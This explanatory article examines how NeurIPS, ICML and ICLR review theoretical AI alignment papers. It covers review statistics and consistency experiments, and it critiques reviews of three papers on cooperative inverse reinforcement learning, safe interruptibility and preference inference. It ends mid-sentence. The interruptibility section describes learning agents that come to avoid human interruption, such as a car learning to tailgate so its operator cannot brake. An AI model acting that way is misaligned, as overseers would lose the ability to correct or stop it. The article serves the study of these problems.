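# How machine learning conferences review theoretical AI alignment papers

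## How conferences review papers, and what a theoretical alignment paper is

Machine learning researchers publish much of their work at large annual conferences, while researchers in other fields would use journals. Three of the leading conferences are NeurIPS (the Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems), ICML (the International Conference on Machine Learning) and ICLR (the International Conference on Learning Representations). All three use peer review, in which volunteers from the field read the submissions and advise on which to accept. In 2025, 20,518 reviewers assessed 21,575 submissions to the main track of NeurIPS, which accepted 5,290 (24.52%), according to NeurIPS's *Reflections on the 2025 Review Process from the Program Committee Chairs* (2025).

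Papers on AI alignment, the study of how to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend, go through the same process. Some consist mainly of definitions, theorems and proofs, with few or no experiments. They compete for places with papers that propose a method and measure how well it works.

### The path of a submission

Authors submit an anonymous paper. In 2026 NeurIPS limits the main text to nine pages but sets no page limit on the appendix, which follows the references and usually contains the proofs. NeurIPS tells reviewers about supplementary material, "You are not required to read it, but you are welcome to." ICLR has the same rule, and in its author guidelines it suggests putting complete proofs in the appendix. An author who follows this advice therefore has no assurance that anyone will check the proof.

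Several reviewers read each paper independently, and each writes a summary, lists strengths and weaknesses, and gives an overall score. Huang (2026), in *The Review Lottery*, counted an average of 3.88 reviews per paper at NeurIPS 2021. Arbuzov, Bei and Mosbacker (2026), in *An ICLR Acceptance Says Less Than It Used To*, assume that each review takes three hours when they estimate what the process costs. A reviewer could check little of a long appendix of unfamiliar mathematics in that time.

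The authors then write a rebuttal, their reply to the reviews before the decision. NeurIPS 2026 allows up to 10,000 characters per review and does not let authors submit a revised paper with the rebuttal. ICLR lets authors upload revisions during the discussion. After the rebuttal, the reviewers discuss the paper with each other and with the area chair, the senior reviewer who weighs the reviews and recommends a decision. The area chair writes a summary with reasons, called the meta-review. Senior area chairs compare recommendations across area chairs, and the program chairs, who run the whole process, decide which papers to accept.

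Area chairs use their own judgment as well as the reviewers' scores. The program chairs of NeurIPS 2025 report that many area chairs argued for accepting papers their reviewers disliked, and that the program chairs often followed these recommendations. In other cases, the conference rejected a highly rated paper after an area chair found a serious problem following the rebuttal. Authors could not answer these late objections because another round of replies would have added weeks to the schedule.

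### What the criteria ask of a proof

NeurIPS reviewers judge quality, clarity, significance and originality. Under quality, the *2025 Reviewer Guidelines* tell them to consider whether claims are "well supported (e.g., by theoretical analysis or experimental results)", so a proof counts as support in its own right. ICML reviewers assess soundness, which explicitly includes whether proofs are correct and rest on reasonable assumptions. There is much more room for opinion about whether assumptions are reasonable than about whether a proof is correct.

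Clarity, at its best, means that an expert reader could reproduce the results. For a theorem, that reader needs every symbol defined and enough of the argument to reconstruct the proof. Significance is whether other people will use or build on the work. For a theorem, this depends largely on whether its assumptions hold in any situation those people care about. Originality can come from a new result, a new proof technique or a new way to frame a problem. Since 2026, NeurIPS has also required authors to choose a contribution type, such as Theory or Negative Results, and reviewers must interpret the four criteria according to that type.

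The overall score fits proofs less well. On its 2025 six-point scale, NeurIPS gives "limited evaluation" as an example of a weakness in a borderline paper and reserves the top grade for papers with "exceptionally strong evaluation". In machine learning, evaluation normally means experiments, so a reviewer who takes those words literally has a reason to mark down a paper of theorems.

Reviewers also rate their own confidence from 1 to 5. A 5 means that the reviewer checked the math carefully. The descriptions of scores of 3 and below include the statement "Math/other details were not carefully checked." The score is one of the few public signs of whether anyone worked through a proof, but it is imperfect. NeurIPS warns its area chairs that a confidence score "may be more a measure of personality".

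### Theoretical alignment papers

A theoretical alignment paper is about making AI systems pursue intended goals, and its main contribution is definitions, theorems and proofs. Many such papers use a Markov decision process (MDP), a model of an agent whose actions move it between states and earn it rewards. An MDP is usually written as a tuple (S, A, P, R, γ), where S is the set of states, A is the set of actions, and P gives the probability of reaching each next state from the current state and action. The reward function R assigns a number to outcomes and so defines the agent's goal. The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much weight later rewards get. A policy is a rule for choosing an action in each state, and an optimal policy has the highest expected total discounted reward.

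Suppose a robot has to carry coffee from a kitchen to a desk. Its designers award 10 points for arrival and subtract 1 point per step, with no discounting (γ = 1). One route takes two steps and knocks over a vase, while another takes four steps and goes around it. The short route earns 10 − 2 = 8 points and the long one earns 10 − 4 = 6, so the optimal policy takes the short route and breaks the vase.

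The points for arrival and steps are a proxy objective, one that the designers gave the robot but that leaves out part of what people want. If keeping the vase is worth v points to the owners, the short route is worth 8 − v to them and the long route is still worth 6. The robot therefore takes the wrong route whenever v is greater than 2.

That last sentence is a small theorem. It holds for every value of v, and we can be sure of it without building the robot. A theoretical alignment paper tries to prove something comparable about a class of MDPs, reward functions or agents. The proof usually takes far more work and relies on assumptions that readers may not find natural.

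Three disputes come up when reviewers judge such papers:

- Reviewers disagree about whether a theorem needs empirical validation, meaning experiments, on simulated or real data, offered as support for a paper's claims.
- Authors with nine pages move their proofs to an appendix, and a reviewer may then doubt a proof without having read it, or accept it on trust.
- Undefined symbols, or one symbol with two meanings, can lead a reviewer to conclude that a result is wrong when it is only hard to read.

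The coffee robot example shows why the first of these is hard to settle. A simulation would reproduce the subtraction and add nothing to the proof, and a sceptical reviewer probably accepts the subtraction already. The reviewer's doubt is about whether, and how often, designers of real systems leave out things like vases, which no proof about the model can establish.

### What the public record can show

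*Does My Rebuttal Matter? (2019)*, a study of reviewing at a conference on language processing, reports that NeurIPS has posted the reviews of accepted papers since 2013. At the time of the study, NeurIPS posted only the post-rebuttal versions, so readers could not see what a reviewer had first written and later softened. It posted nothing about rejected papers.

NeurIPS and ICML now release rejected papers only if their authors opt in, and few do. Xu, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Reviewer Scores Are Not Comparable Across Research Areas in ML Peer Review*, found about 4,562 accepted papers in the public NeurIPS 2024 data and only 268 rejected ones. In the survey reported in *ML Researchers Support Openness in Peer Review* (2025), over 80% of respondents favoured releasing the reviews of accepted papers, but only 27.1% favoured releasing rejected manuscripts.

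Two venues publish much more. ICLR keeps every submission public with its authors' names and reviews, including rejected and withdrawn submissions. The journal *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* (TMLR) also keeps rejected submissions online, according to its *Submission Guidelines and Editorial Policies*, except papers that an editor turns away without review. ICLR's 2026 record is unusual because the conference reset all scores to their values before the rebuttal. It did so after someone exploited a flaw in the reviewing website during the discussion period and released the identities of authors and reviewers.

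For NeurIPS, then, the public reviews mostly contain objections that did not prevent a paper's acceptance. If reviewers regularly got theoretical alignment papers rejected for lacking experiments, the public record would include almost none of those cases. It would mostly cover accepted papers, some of which might include experiments added in anticipation of that objection. The public reviews may also be better than average. *Is Peer Review Really in Decline?* (2026) treats measurements of review quality at opt-in venues as an upper bound, because acceptance and the choice to publish can both favour good reviews.

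Even a complete set of reviews leaves out the private discussion between reviewers and the area chair. The NeurIPS 2025 chairs noticed reviewers who raised their scores just to end an exchange with the authors, then stayed silent or critical in that discussion. A higher score after a rebuttal is therefore weak evidence that the rebuttal persuaded the reviewer.

### Two committees, one paper

NeurIPS has twice directly tested how much a verdict depends on who reviews the paper. Cortes and Lawrence (2021), in *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review*, describe the first test, which they ran as program chairs in 2014. They chose 170 of the 1,678 submissions at random. They formed two committees, dividing the reviewers randomly and the area chairs by hand so that both committees covered the same expertise. Each chosen paper went through the full process with both committees, including separate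 rebuttals, and the conference accepted it if either committee did. Of the 166 papers that finished, both committees accepted 22, both rejected 101, and they disagreed on 43.

The 2021 program chairs repeated the experiment on a larger scale. They duplicated 10% of submissions and gave each copy its own reviewers, area chair and senior area chair, who did not know that a second copy existed. Their analysis, *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2023), covers the 882 duplicated papers still under review when the first reviews came out.

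| | 2014 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Papers judged twice | 166 | 882 |
| Split decisions | 43 (25.9%) | 203 (23.0%) |
| Split decisions expected from random choice | 37.5% | 35.1% |
| Acceptances that the other committee rejected | about 49% | 50.6% |
| Rejections that the other committee accepted | 17.5% | 14.9% |
| Correlation of the committees' average scores | 0.55 | 0.59 |

The committees did better than chance, mainly because they agreed on many of the papers to reject. A second committee would have replaced about half of the accepted papers. The 2021 disagreement rate of 23.0% slightly understates disagreement, because it counts 118 papers as agreements even though their authors withdrew them after seeing the reviews. Without those papers, the committees disagreed on 203 of 764, or 26.6%. However, many of the disagreements were close. Area chairs could mark a decision as one they would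 not mind seeing reversed. If a disagreement counts as agreement when at least one of the two decisions was marked this way, the rate falls from 23.0% to 16.0%.

Beygelzimer and colleagues asked area chairs and senior area chairs why the two committees had disagreed on their papers, and 48% of the answers described a borderline paper that could have gone either way. Some disagreements arose because one committee found a serious problem, such as an incorrect proof, that the other missed. These cases matter more for a theoretical alignment paper than the borderline ones do, because the same faulty proof could pass or fail depending on who checked it. The two committees also reached unanimous but opposite decisions on 24 papers.

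No conference has repeated the experiment since, but researchers have estimated disagreement from public scores. Huang puts disagreement between two hypothetical ICLR committees at 20–25% for 2017 to 2025, with no robust trend. The true rate may be somewhat higher, because the same method gave 21.9% for conditions like those of NeurIPS 2021, where the experiment found 26.6%. Arbuzov and colleagues simulated ICLR from first-round ratings, given before the rebuttal, and found that a rerun would accept 56% of the originally accepted papers in 2023 and 47% in 2027. In final scores, they too found no trend from 2018 to 2025.

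Acceptance rates also differ between subjects for papers with similar scores. Among ICLR papers with an average score near 5.0, Xu and colleagues found acceptance rates averaging 52.6% in the five most favoured topics and 6.6% in the five least favoured. Those topics are the extremes, and in 2026 the median gap between two topics at that score was about 6 percentage points. Still, a 5 may not predict the same decision for a paper on learning theory as for one on language models.

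Cortes and Lawrence modelled each 2014 score as the sum of the quality all reviewers of the paper perceive (variance 1.28), the reviewer's general leniency (0.24), and that reviewer's particular opinion of the paper (1.27). After correction for leniency, about half of the variation in scores was opinion that the other reviewers did not share. The model covers scores, not written objections, but it is a good reason to read one reviewer's demand for experiments as one person's view until reviewers of other papers make the same demand.

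These experiments measure inconsistency between committees, so they can't detect a bias that the committees share. Cortes and Lawrence point out that two committees could agree perfectly and both be wrong, and that some variation may even protect a type of paper that reviewers would otherwise always reject. If both committees undervalued papers without experiments, for example, both would reject them, and the result would count as agreement.

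## Undefined symbols and doubtful proofs in two early papers (2016 and 2017)

In 2016 and 2017, NeurIPS (which used the acronym NIPS until 2018) accepted two theoretical alignment papers whose reviews are public. A reviewer of each paper doubted a proof in its appendix. Both appendices are online, so anyone can check the doubted steps, which are correct. The 2017 appendix contains a mistake in a different proof, but no reviewer mentioned it.

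### A robot that shares a reward it cannot see

*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) starts from an existing method, inverse reinforcement learning, in which a robot watches a person act, assumes that the person acts optimally, and infers the person's reward function. The paper names two flaws in using this method for alignment. A robot that watches someone make coffee could end up wanting coffee for itself, and a person who makes coffee efficiently while ignoring the robot is a poor teacher.

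The paper replaces this method with a game for two players, a human H and a robot R. At every step, both players receive the same reward, which depends on a parameter θ that only H knows. R starts with a belief, a probability for each possible value of θ, and revises it as it watches H. H has a reason to teach R because H receives more reward when R understands θ.

In the paper's example, H makes two paperclips, two staples, or one of each. R then makes 90 paperclips, 90 staples, or 50 of each. A paperclip is worth θ and a staple is worth 1 − θ. Suppose θ = 0.49, so H slightly prefers staples.

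- If H ignores the robot and makes two staples, H's items are worth 2 × 0.51 = 1.02. R concludes that θ is below 0.5 and makes 90 staples, worth 45.9. The total is 46.92.
- If H makes one of each, H's items are worth 1. R concludes that H values both items equally and makes 50 of each, worth 50. The total is 51.

H gives up 0.02 in the first round and gains 4.1 in the second. Theorem 3 of the paper states that games like this exist, so a person's best way to teach a robot can differ from an expert's normal behaviour.

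Theorem 1 is about computing the best pair of policies. When two players know different things, this problem is extremely hard in general, and standard algorithms take doubly exponential time. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore replace the two players with one imaginary coordinator, C, who sees only what both players see, which excludes θ. At each step, C chooses an action for R and a decision rule for H, which is a table listing an action for every possible value of θ. H then looks up the true value and takes the action listed for it.

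The coordinator faces a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), an MDP in which the agent cannot see the whole state. The hidden state is the world state together with θ, so there are |S| · |Θ| states, where Θ is the set of possible values of θ. Researchers can apply ordinary POMDP algorithms to this problem.

The reduction makes the action space much larger, as the 2016 paper acknowledged, because the coordinator must choose among all possible tables. With 5 human actions and 10 possible values of θ, there are 5¹⁰ tables, or almost 10 million. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues, 2018) removed this exponential factor by using the fact that the human already knows everything relevant. The two papers share three authors.

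### The four reviews of the 2016 paper

The reviews on NIPS's page for *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016) don't include overall scores or a rebuttal. All four reviewers gave their confidence as 2, which was then labelled "Confident (read it all; understood it all reasonably well)". These ratings don't show whether anyone worked through the proofs. On the 2025 scale, a 2 would mean that the reviewer had not carefully checked the mathematics.

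Reviewer 1 found the work novel but wanted "real experimental result" to show that the method works in practice. The paper's experiments were all simulated. A simulated human steered a robot around a grid, and the robot then had to collect reward by itself. The experiments in the June 2016 version used 500 random reward functions in each condition and measured regret, the reward lost because the robot did not know the true reward function. With three features in the reward function, average regret was 11.3 after a normal expert demonstration and 0.2 after a demonstration designed to teach. With ten features, the figures were 16.1 and 4.3.

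These results support the claim that teaching helps if people teach the way the algorithm does. Neither the results nor the theorems show whether real people do. Reviewer 1's request was therefore reasonable as a question about usefulness, but no answer to it could affect whether Theorem 1 or Theorem 3 is true.

The same reviewer asked whether the office example works only because H and R have different abilities, and it does. If R, like H, could make only two items, H would get a total reward of 2.04 at θ = 0.49 by making two staples and at most 2.02 by making one of each, so H would have no reason to teach. Theorem 3 still holds because it is only the claim that some games of this kind exist. The simulation is a better answer to the reviewer, since the human and the robot have the same moves there and teaching still helps.

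Reviewer 2, whose opinion was "quite mixed", liked the framework but found the proofs "a bit hand wavy" and the theoretical results straightforward. Reviewer 3 also thought the theorems were not particularly deep, and judged that the paper's value depended on how realistic the model was. Neither reviewer said a result was wrong.

Reviewer 4 was the harshest and called the overall contribution "doubtful". Part of this judgment seems to rest on a misreading. The reviewer objected that the assumption of expert demonstrations is too strong for practical use, but the paper makes much the same criticism and supports it with Theorem 3. The other main objections were to the proofs of Theorems 1 and 3.

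### Was the proof of Theorem 1 wrong?

Reviewer 4 wrote that the appendix proof of Theorem 1 was "either wrong or not clear enough". The reviewer objected to one sentence, "R can also simulate C", saying that it contradicts the definition of the coordinator's actions because those actions include a decision rule for H.

The worry is presumably that the robot cannot work out the human's part without knowing θ. But a decision rule is a table with an entry for every value of θ, so the robot can compute it without knowing which entry the human will use. The coordinator also chooses the table using only information that the robot has, so the robot can repeat the coordinator's calculation and take the action meant for it. The sentence is true, and two more sentences of explanation would probably have prevented the objection.

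The disputed sentence is also unnecessary for Theorem 1 as stated. Under the theorem, for any pair of policies in the game, some coordinator policy earns the same reward, which requires C to imitate H and R. The disputed sentence covers the opposite direction, in which R imitates C. The authors need that direction later, to turn a solution of the POMDP back into policies for two separate players.

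Reviewer 2's phrase "hand wavy" fairly describes the rest of the proof. For example, the paper uses the symbol h for what has happened so far and calls it the "action history". But the paper's definition lets policies depend on past states as well as past actions, so h has to include both.

Reviewer 4 also objected that the proof of Theorem 3 was mathematically unsound, but named no faulty step. The proof is the office example. The paper gives the best decision rule and calls its derivation "straightforward" without showing it, though it takes only two lines. Making two staples leads to 92 staples in total, worth 92(1 − θ), while making one of each leads to 51 of each, worth 51. The mixed choice is therefore better than two staples when θ is above 41/92 (about 0.446) and, by symmetry, better than two paperclips when θ is below 51/92 (about 0.554). An expert who ignores the robot makes one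 of each only when θ is exactly 0.5, so the two rules differ, which is all the theorem requires.

An area chair who read the reviewer's phrase "either wrong or not clear enough" would have had to do this work to find out which it was. That was the most important question, because a wrong theorem is a reason to reject a paper, while an unclear one can be a reason to ask for edits.

### How one undefined symbol blocks a check

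Two reviewers separately noticed that a symbol in Corollary 1 had no definition. The corollary follows from Theorem 1 and states what the two players need to remember in order to act optimally. The June 2016 version gives it as

$$\pi^{H*}: S \times \Delta_\Theta \times \Theta \to A^H, \qquad \pi^{R*}: S \times \Delta_\Theta \to A^R$$

The right half describes an optimal policy for the robot, which takes a world state from S and an element of $\Delta_\Theta$ and returns one of the robot's actions. The human's policy, on the left, also takes the true value of θ. The meaning of both policies depends on what $\Delta_\Theta$ is, but neither the main text nor the appendix explains it.

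Reviewer 1 correctly guessed that the undefined symbol means the set of the robot's possible beliefs, which are all the probability distributions over Θ. The corollary is then true, and it is useful because the robot can discard the history of the game and keep only its current belief.

If $\Delta_\Theta$ is instead the set of single best estimates of θ, the corollary is false. Two robots in a version of the office game, where the robot may first ask H a question, give a counterexample. One robot is certain that θ = 0.5. The other gives θ = 0 and θ = 1 equal probability, so its average estimate is also 0.5. Without asking, each robot should make 50 of each item and earn 50. The certain robot gains nothing by asking, but the uncertain robot would learn which item H wants, make 90 of it and earn 90. The two robots should therefore act differently even though they have the same estimate.

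Without a definition, a reader has no definite claim to check, and a reader who assumes the wrong definition could find an apparent error in the proof. The appendix also uses a small δ for H's decision rules, which makes a wrong guess easier. Reviewer 4 wrote the missing symbol as a small delta.

In the conference proceedings, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues replaced the formula with words. Corollary 1 there says that an optimal policy pair "only depends on the current state and R's belief". This wording avoids the undefined symbol but is less accurate than the formula, which correctly made H's policy depend on θ as well. Without that dependence, H could not teach R anything about θ. Readers will probably work this out from the rest of the paper.

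The authors acted on several other comments in the main text:

- Reviewer 2 noted that "br" had no definition. The proceedings version explains a best response as the policy that maximizes reward given a fixed policy for the other player.
- Reviewer 2 disliked the term "Nash equilibrium" for a cooperative game. The authors changed their main claims to refer to optimal policy pairs.
- Reviewer 3 thought that some readers might not know the story of King Midas, so the authors added a sentence about it.

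The paper kept the formal definition of the coordinator's problem in the appendix, although Reviewer 2 had asked for it to be moved to the main text. Reviewer 3 pointed out that a bold H meant the human while a plain H meant the time horizon, the number of steps in the game, and suggested using T for the horizon. But the paper already used T for the probabilities of moving between states, so the change would have given T two meanings.

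### Interruptions that agents should not learn from

*Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (El Mhamdi, Guerraoui and colleagues, 2017) is about human operators who interrupt a learning system, for example by taking the wheel of a self-driving car. If interruptions affect the rewards, the system may learn to avoid them. Laurent Orseau and Stuart Armstrong had already defined "safe interruptibility" for a single agent. Roughly, the agent must learn a policy that would be optimal if the interruptions stopped. The 2017 paper extends the idea to several agents that learn at the same time.

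The paper illustrates the problem with two cars on a narrow road. Adam, in the front car, sometimes takes over and brakes, which slows both cars, but he does not dare to brake when Bob's car is close behind. Bob's car therefore learns to follow too closely, and Adam can no longer brake when there is snow on the road.

The agents in the paper learn Q-values, which are estimates of the total future reward from taking an action in a state. Usually an agent picks the action with the highest Q-value, and with probability ε it explores by picking an action at random. An operator who tries to interrupt an agent succeeds with probability θ. (This θ has nothing to do with the reward parameter in the 2016 paper.) Dynamic safe interruptibility has two conditions:

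1. The probability θ can rise towards 1 over time while the agents still try every action in every state infinitely often.
2. Given the current Q-values, the state and the action, the probabilities of the next Q-values do not depend on θ.

The second condition covers a single learning step. The authors acknowledge that interruptions can still make some situations more frequent, and so influence which of several stable outcomes the agents reach.

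The second condition can fail in a two-agent game. Agents a and b each choose 0 or 1, and both receive a reward of 1 if their choices match. Each agent sees only its own action. Suppose b prefers 1 and explores with probability ε = 0.1, so without interruptions it plays 0 in 5% of rounds. If an operator forces b to play 1 with probability θ = 0.8, b plays 0 in only 1% of rounds. When a plays 0, its chance of a reward then falls from 5% to 1%. Agent a therefore learns from the interruptions of b, because they change its Q-values.

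The paper's remedy is to tell all agents when any of them is interrupted and to delete those rounds from the data. In the remaining rounds, b again plays 0 in 5% of cases. Lemma 1, which the paper needs for its final theorem, is the claim that this works in general.

### The disputed step in Lemma 1

NIPS's page for *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2017) has three reviews, with no scores or confidence ratings. Reviewer 1 had evidently read the appendix closely, and objected to the third equality in the proof of Lemma 1. The reviewer thought that one probability lacked a condition on the joint action, the combined choice of all the agents. With that condition, the authors could not have moved the term outside a sum, and the proof would have failed.

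The step splits the probability that the agents take joint action a and no interruption happens, which can be done correctly in two ways. One multiplies the probability of a by the probability of no interruption given a. The other multiplies the probability of no interruption by the probability of a given no interruption. The reviewer's objection fits the first way, but the 2017 preprint uses the second, in which the probability of no interruption is the same for every joint action and so can move outside the sum. Unless this line was different in the submitted version, the objection was mistaken.

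The calculation is also longer than it needs to be. It adds up the probabilities of each possible outcome occurring without an interruption to get the probability of no interruption. This follows immediately from the rules of probability, so the proof could have stated it in one line and given the reviewer nothing to doubt.

The formula just below divides by the probability of no interruption without conditioning on the Q-values. The omission matters if a reader takes the formula literally, because an agent's Q-values affect the probability that its action came from an interruption. The preceding line includes the condition, so this is almost certainly a typing error.

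The paper's assumption about how interruptions happen deserves more attention. In its model, the chance of an interruption does not depend on what the agents would otherwise have done or on where their actions lead. The appendix explains that if operators instead interrupt only when the system reaches one particular state, deleting those rounds removes that state from the data, and the agents learn that it is unreachable. The lemma therefore does not cover an operator who waits to see where an action is leading before stepping in. None of the three reviewers discussed this limit.

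### A mistake that the reviews do not mention

In Theorem 1, the 2017 paper gives two schedules for reducing ε and raising θ. It claims that both meet the first condition, that agents keep trying everything, even if an operator tries to interrupt all m agents at every step. In the first schedule, the preprint sets ε to c/n^(1/m) at the n-th visit to a state and the chance of escaping interruption, 1 − θ, to c′/n^(1/m), where c and c′ are constants between 0 and 1.

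Some joint actions occur only if all m agents explore and escape interruption in the same round. The appendix bounds the probability of this by the product of εᵐ and (1 − θ)ᵐ, which it gives as proportional to 1/n. But each factor is already proportional to 1/n, so the product is proportional to 1/n².

To conclude that the agents try every action infinitely often, the proof needs a sum that grows without limit. The sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … does, but 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … never exceeds 1.65. For example, if two agents have two actions each, c = c′ = 1, and the interruptions always force the actions that the agents already prefer, then the expected number of times that both agents take their other action at the same time is about 0.41 over an unlimited number of visits. In many runs, they would never do so.

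The error has a limited effect because the second schedule uses logarithms, which change slowly enough for the argument to go through, and the later theorems need only one schedule that works. Replacing 1/m with 1/(2m) in the exponents would fix the first schedule. That schedule also appears in the main text of a line-numbered draft by El Mhamdi and colleagues, so a reviewer could have seen the formula without opening the appendix, although the faulty multiplication is only in the appendix. AI proof-checking tools might now catch this kind of mistake.

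Reviewer 1 had called the paper "mostly technically correct". The reviewer wrote that the light formalism made the ideas easy to follow but the appendix harder to proofread, "so I can't be 100% confident about the results". The general doubt was justified, but the specific objection was not. Reviewer 3 thought the theory seemed sound, but added "I am not an expert in this area".

### Typing errors, names and a request for experiments

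Reviewer 1 also listed more than a dozen small corrections. Most of these errors are still in the preprint, so readers can use it to check whether the reviewer was right, but not to find out what the authors later changed. The remarks below could affect how a reader understands the mathematics.

| Reviewer 1's remark | What the 2017 preprint has | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| q has no definition in the proof of Theorem 4 | No definition there, and two different uses of q in earlier proofs | The proof works if q is any single number |
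| γ has no definition | A definition in Section 2, as the discount factor | None, since the reviewer missed it |
| An agent's index is missing in the proof of Theorem 2 | A formula that uses all agents' Q-values where the definition uses one agent's | The reader has to correct the formula to follow the step |
| Definition 2 should be called "dynamic safe interruptibility" | The name "safe interruptibility", which already had another meaning | A reader may think that the theorems prove the older property |

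Reviewer 1 also asked whether the new property implies the old one, or the reverse. Neither implies the other. An agent that never updates its Q-values can still explore forever, and it satisfies the second condition because its next values do not depend on θ. But it need not learn a good policy, so it can lack the older property. Conversely, an agent could take somewhat smaller learning steps when interruptions are more frequent and still end up with an optimal policy, so it would have the older property but not the new one. Because the two properties share a name, a reader could easily assume that the paper had extended the older guarantee to many agents, when it had proved something different.

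Reviewer 2 was more concerned about scope and did not dispute the proofs. The analysis covers agents that store a separate value for every state and action, while most applications use neural networks or other approximations. The reviewer also wrote that "some (synthetic) experiments" would be nice, to show how the exploration schedules perform when interruptions are less extreme than the worst case. The tone was mild, and it is hard to tell how much the lack of experiments counted against the paper. The December 2017 press release *How can humans keep the upper hand on artificial intelligence?*, from the authors' university, EPFL, still described a simulation of shuttle buses in the Swiss city of Sion as something researchers could do.

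If the authors had run such experiments and also simulated the worst case with the first schedule, they would probably have noticed that the agents stopped trying some joint actions.

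## A theorem about inferring preferences, and a reviewer who wanted human data (2018)

In 2018, a NeurIPS reviewer criticised a theoretical alignment paper because it included no experiment in which people performed a task. The paper's first theorem is that a robot cannot work out what people want from their behaviour alone, however much of it the robot observes. Human data could not have changed that theorem, but another part of the paper depended on facts about people.

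*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, by Mindermann and Armstrong, starts from inverse reinforcement learning, in which a robot infers a person's reward function from behaviour. Some algorithms allow for random errors, but people also make systematic ones, such as underestimating how long a job will take. The robot therefore knows neither the reward function nor how the person turns it into actions.

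### One choice, several explanations

Mindermann and Armstrong call the second unknown a planner. A planner p maps a reward function R to a policy. A pair (p, R) is compatible with a person's policy π if p(R) = π, meaning that the pair predicts everything the person does.

Suppose a person always chooses a over b. At least three pairs are compatible with this.

| Planner | Reward for a | Reward for b | Person's choice | Choice of a robot that maximises this reward |
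|---|---|---|---|---|
| Picks the highest reward | 1 | 0 | a | a |
| Picks the lowest reward | −1 | 0 | a | b |
| Always picks a | 0 | 0 | a | Either |

If the first row is correct, a robot that adopts the second row's reward function picks *b*, because 0 is more than −1, and the person gets the opposite of what they want. Watching the person choose *a* another thousand times would not help, since all three rows predict that choice.

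Theorem 1 generalises the example by showing that, for any policy and any reward function, some planner maps the reward function to the policy. The one-line proof uses a planner that ignores the reward function and always returns the policy. The result does not depend on a shortage of data, because the paper assumes that the robot already knows what the person would do in every state.

The paper also gives a bound on the robot's regret, the reward it loses by not knowing the true reward function. If rewards lie between −1 and 1, the worst possible regret in a single choice between two actions is 2, when the robot picks an action worth −1 and the other is worth 1. A robot that knows nothing about the reward function can reduce its expected regret in this case to 1 by tossing a coin, because it then earns 0 on average while the best action earns 1. In general, for any policy, some reward function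 makes the robot's regret at least half of the maximum.

### Why preferring simple explanations may not help

Machine learning researchers call results of this kind No Free Lunch theorems and seldom worry about them, because an algorithm can usually avoid the problem by favoring simple explanations, following Occam's razor. The paper's main contribution is an argument that this doesn't work for inferring preferences. The argument measures simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces an object, and has three steps.

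1. A program that produces a compatible pair needs only a short extra instruction, "apply p to R", to produce the policy. No compatible pair can therefore be much shorter than the shortest program for the policy itself.
2. Some absurd pairs come close to that minimum. One consists of a planner that follows the policy regardless, with a reward of 0 for everything. Another consists of a planner that takes the action with the highest immediate reward, and a reward function that gives 1 for whatever the person would do and 0 for anything else. Each takes only a few more instructions than the policy.
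3. Every pair has an opposite, written (−p, −R), that reverses the reward function and also reverses how the planner responds to it. The two reversals cancel, so the behaviour is the same, and they cost only a few instructions.

Suppose the shortest program for a person's policy is 1,000,000 bits long and each of these additions adds at most 100 bits. Each absurd pair then takes at most 1,000,100 bits. If the true pair takes 1,200,000, a robot that prefers short programs will choose an absurd one.

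*On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) describes a student who starts writing a paper a month before the deadline, expects it to take two weeks, and misses the deadline. A sensible observer concludes that the student wanted to finish and misjudged the time. Under the second absurd pair, the student wanted everything that happened, including missing the deadline. A robot that adopted this reward function would help the student miss the next deadline.

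The weak point is the assumption that the true pair is much longer than the policy, which Mindermann and Armstrong offer only as a conjecture. They argue that a true account of a person has to describe biases in great detail. For example, irrelevant numbers affect what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. They add that cultures differ in how they explain the same behaviour, and that philosophers and economists have failed to find a simple account of human rationality.

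These are good reasons to think that the true pair is complex, but the conjecture requires it to be more complex than the policy, which is also enormously complex. The shortest description of everything a person would do might consist of their goals and their biases. In that case the absurd pairs, which contain the policy, would be slightly longer than the true one, and Occam's razor would favor the true pair. The detail about biases partly answers this objection. The true pair determines how far each action falls short of the person's goals, and a program for the policy need not contain that information. But if some short program could compute the biases from the policy, the information would add almost no complexity. Nobody has found such a program, which is some evidence that none exists.

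The third step does not need the conjecture, and it is more worrying because the opposite reward function is the worst one a robot could adopt. The argument is weaker if the reversal makes the program even slightly longer, because the standard weighting halves a program's weight for each extra bit. If the reversal added 10 bits, the shorter pair would be 1,024 times as likely as its opposite. But which of the two is shorter depends on the programming language. Engineers often describe a machine as minimising a cost when they could equally say that it maximises a reward, and neither description is obviously simpler.

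### The three reviews

NeurIPS's page for *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2018) includes the reviews but not the scores or the rebuttal. The reviewers agreed that the paper raised a real problem but disagreed about almost everything else.

Reviewer 1 thought the paper was right that existing methods neglect obvious difficulties, but found it "very high level, with strong claims", and with few facts to support them. The reviewer noted the absence of human participants and said the paper barely discussed research on human factors, but admitted to not knowing the literature on human factors and psychology. The reviewer also questioned the paper's significance, saying that it offered few solutions and that researchers already knew inverse reinforcement learning leaves the reward function ambiguous. The reviewer wrote that existing methods "still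 produce close enough performances".

Reviewer 2 called the quality, originality and significance excellent. The reviewer followed the proofs line by line, was puzzled by a function called B when it first appeared, and understood its purpose ten lines later when it cancelled out. The reviewer also corrected a line that had (p, R) instead of (−p, −R), an error that matters because the paper is about reversed signs.

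Reviewer 3 called the result about simplicity novel and important, but also made the two most damaging objections. The first was that Tom Everitt and colleagues had already proved the No Free Lunch theorem in 2017, for a robot that sees a corrupted version of its reward. The planner in the new paper plays the same role as the corruption in theirs, so the reviewer saw little new in moving the theorem to a new setting.

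The second objection was to an assumption in the proof that the true pair is complex. With ℓ for the length of the shortest program, the submitted paper assumed that

$$\ell(\pi, B) > \ell(\pi) + 5C$$

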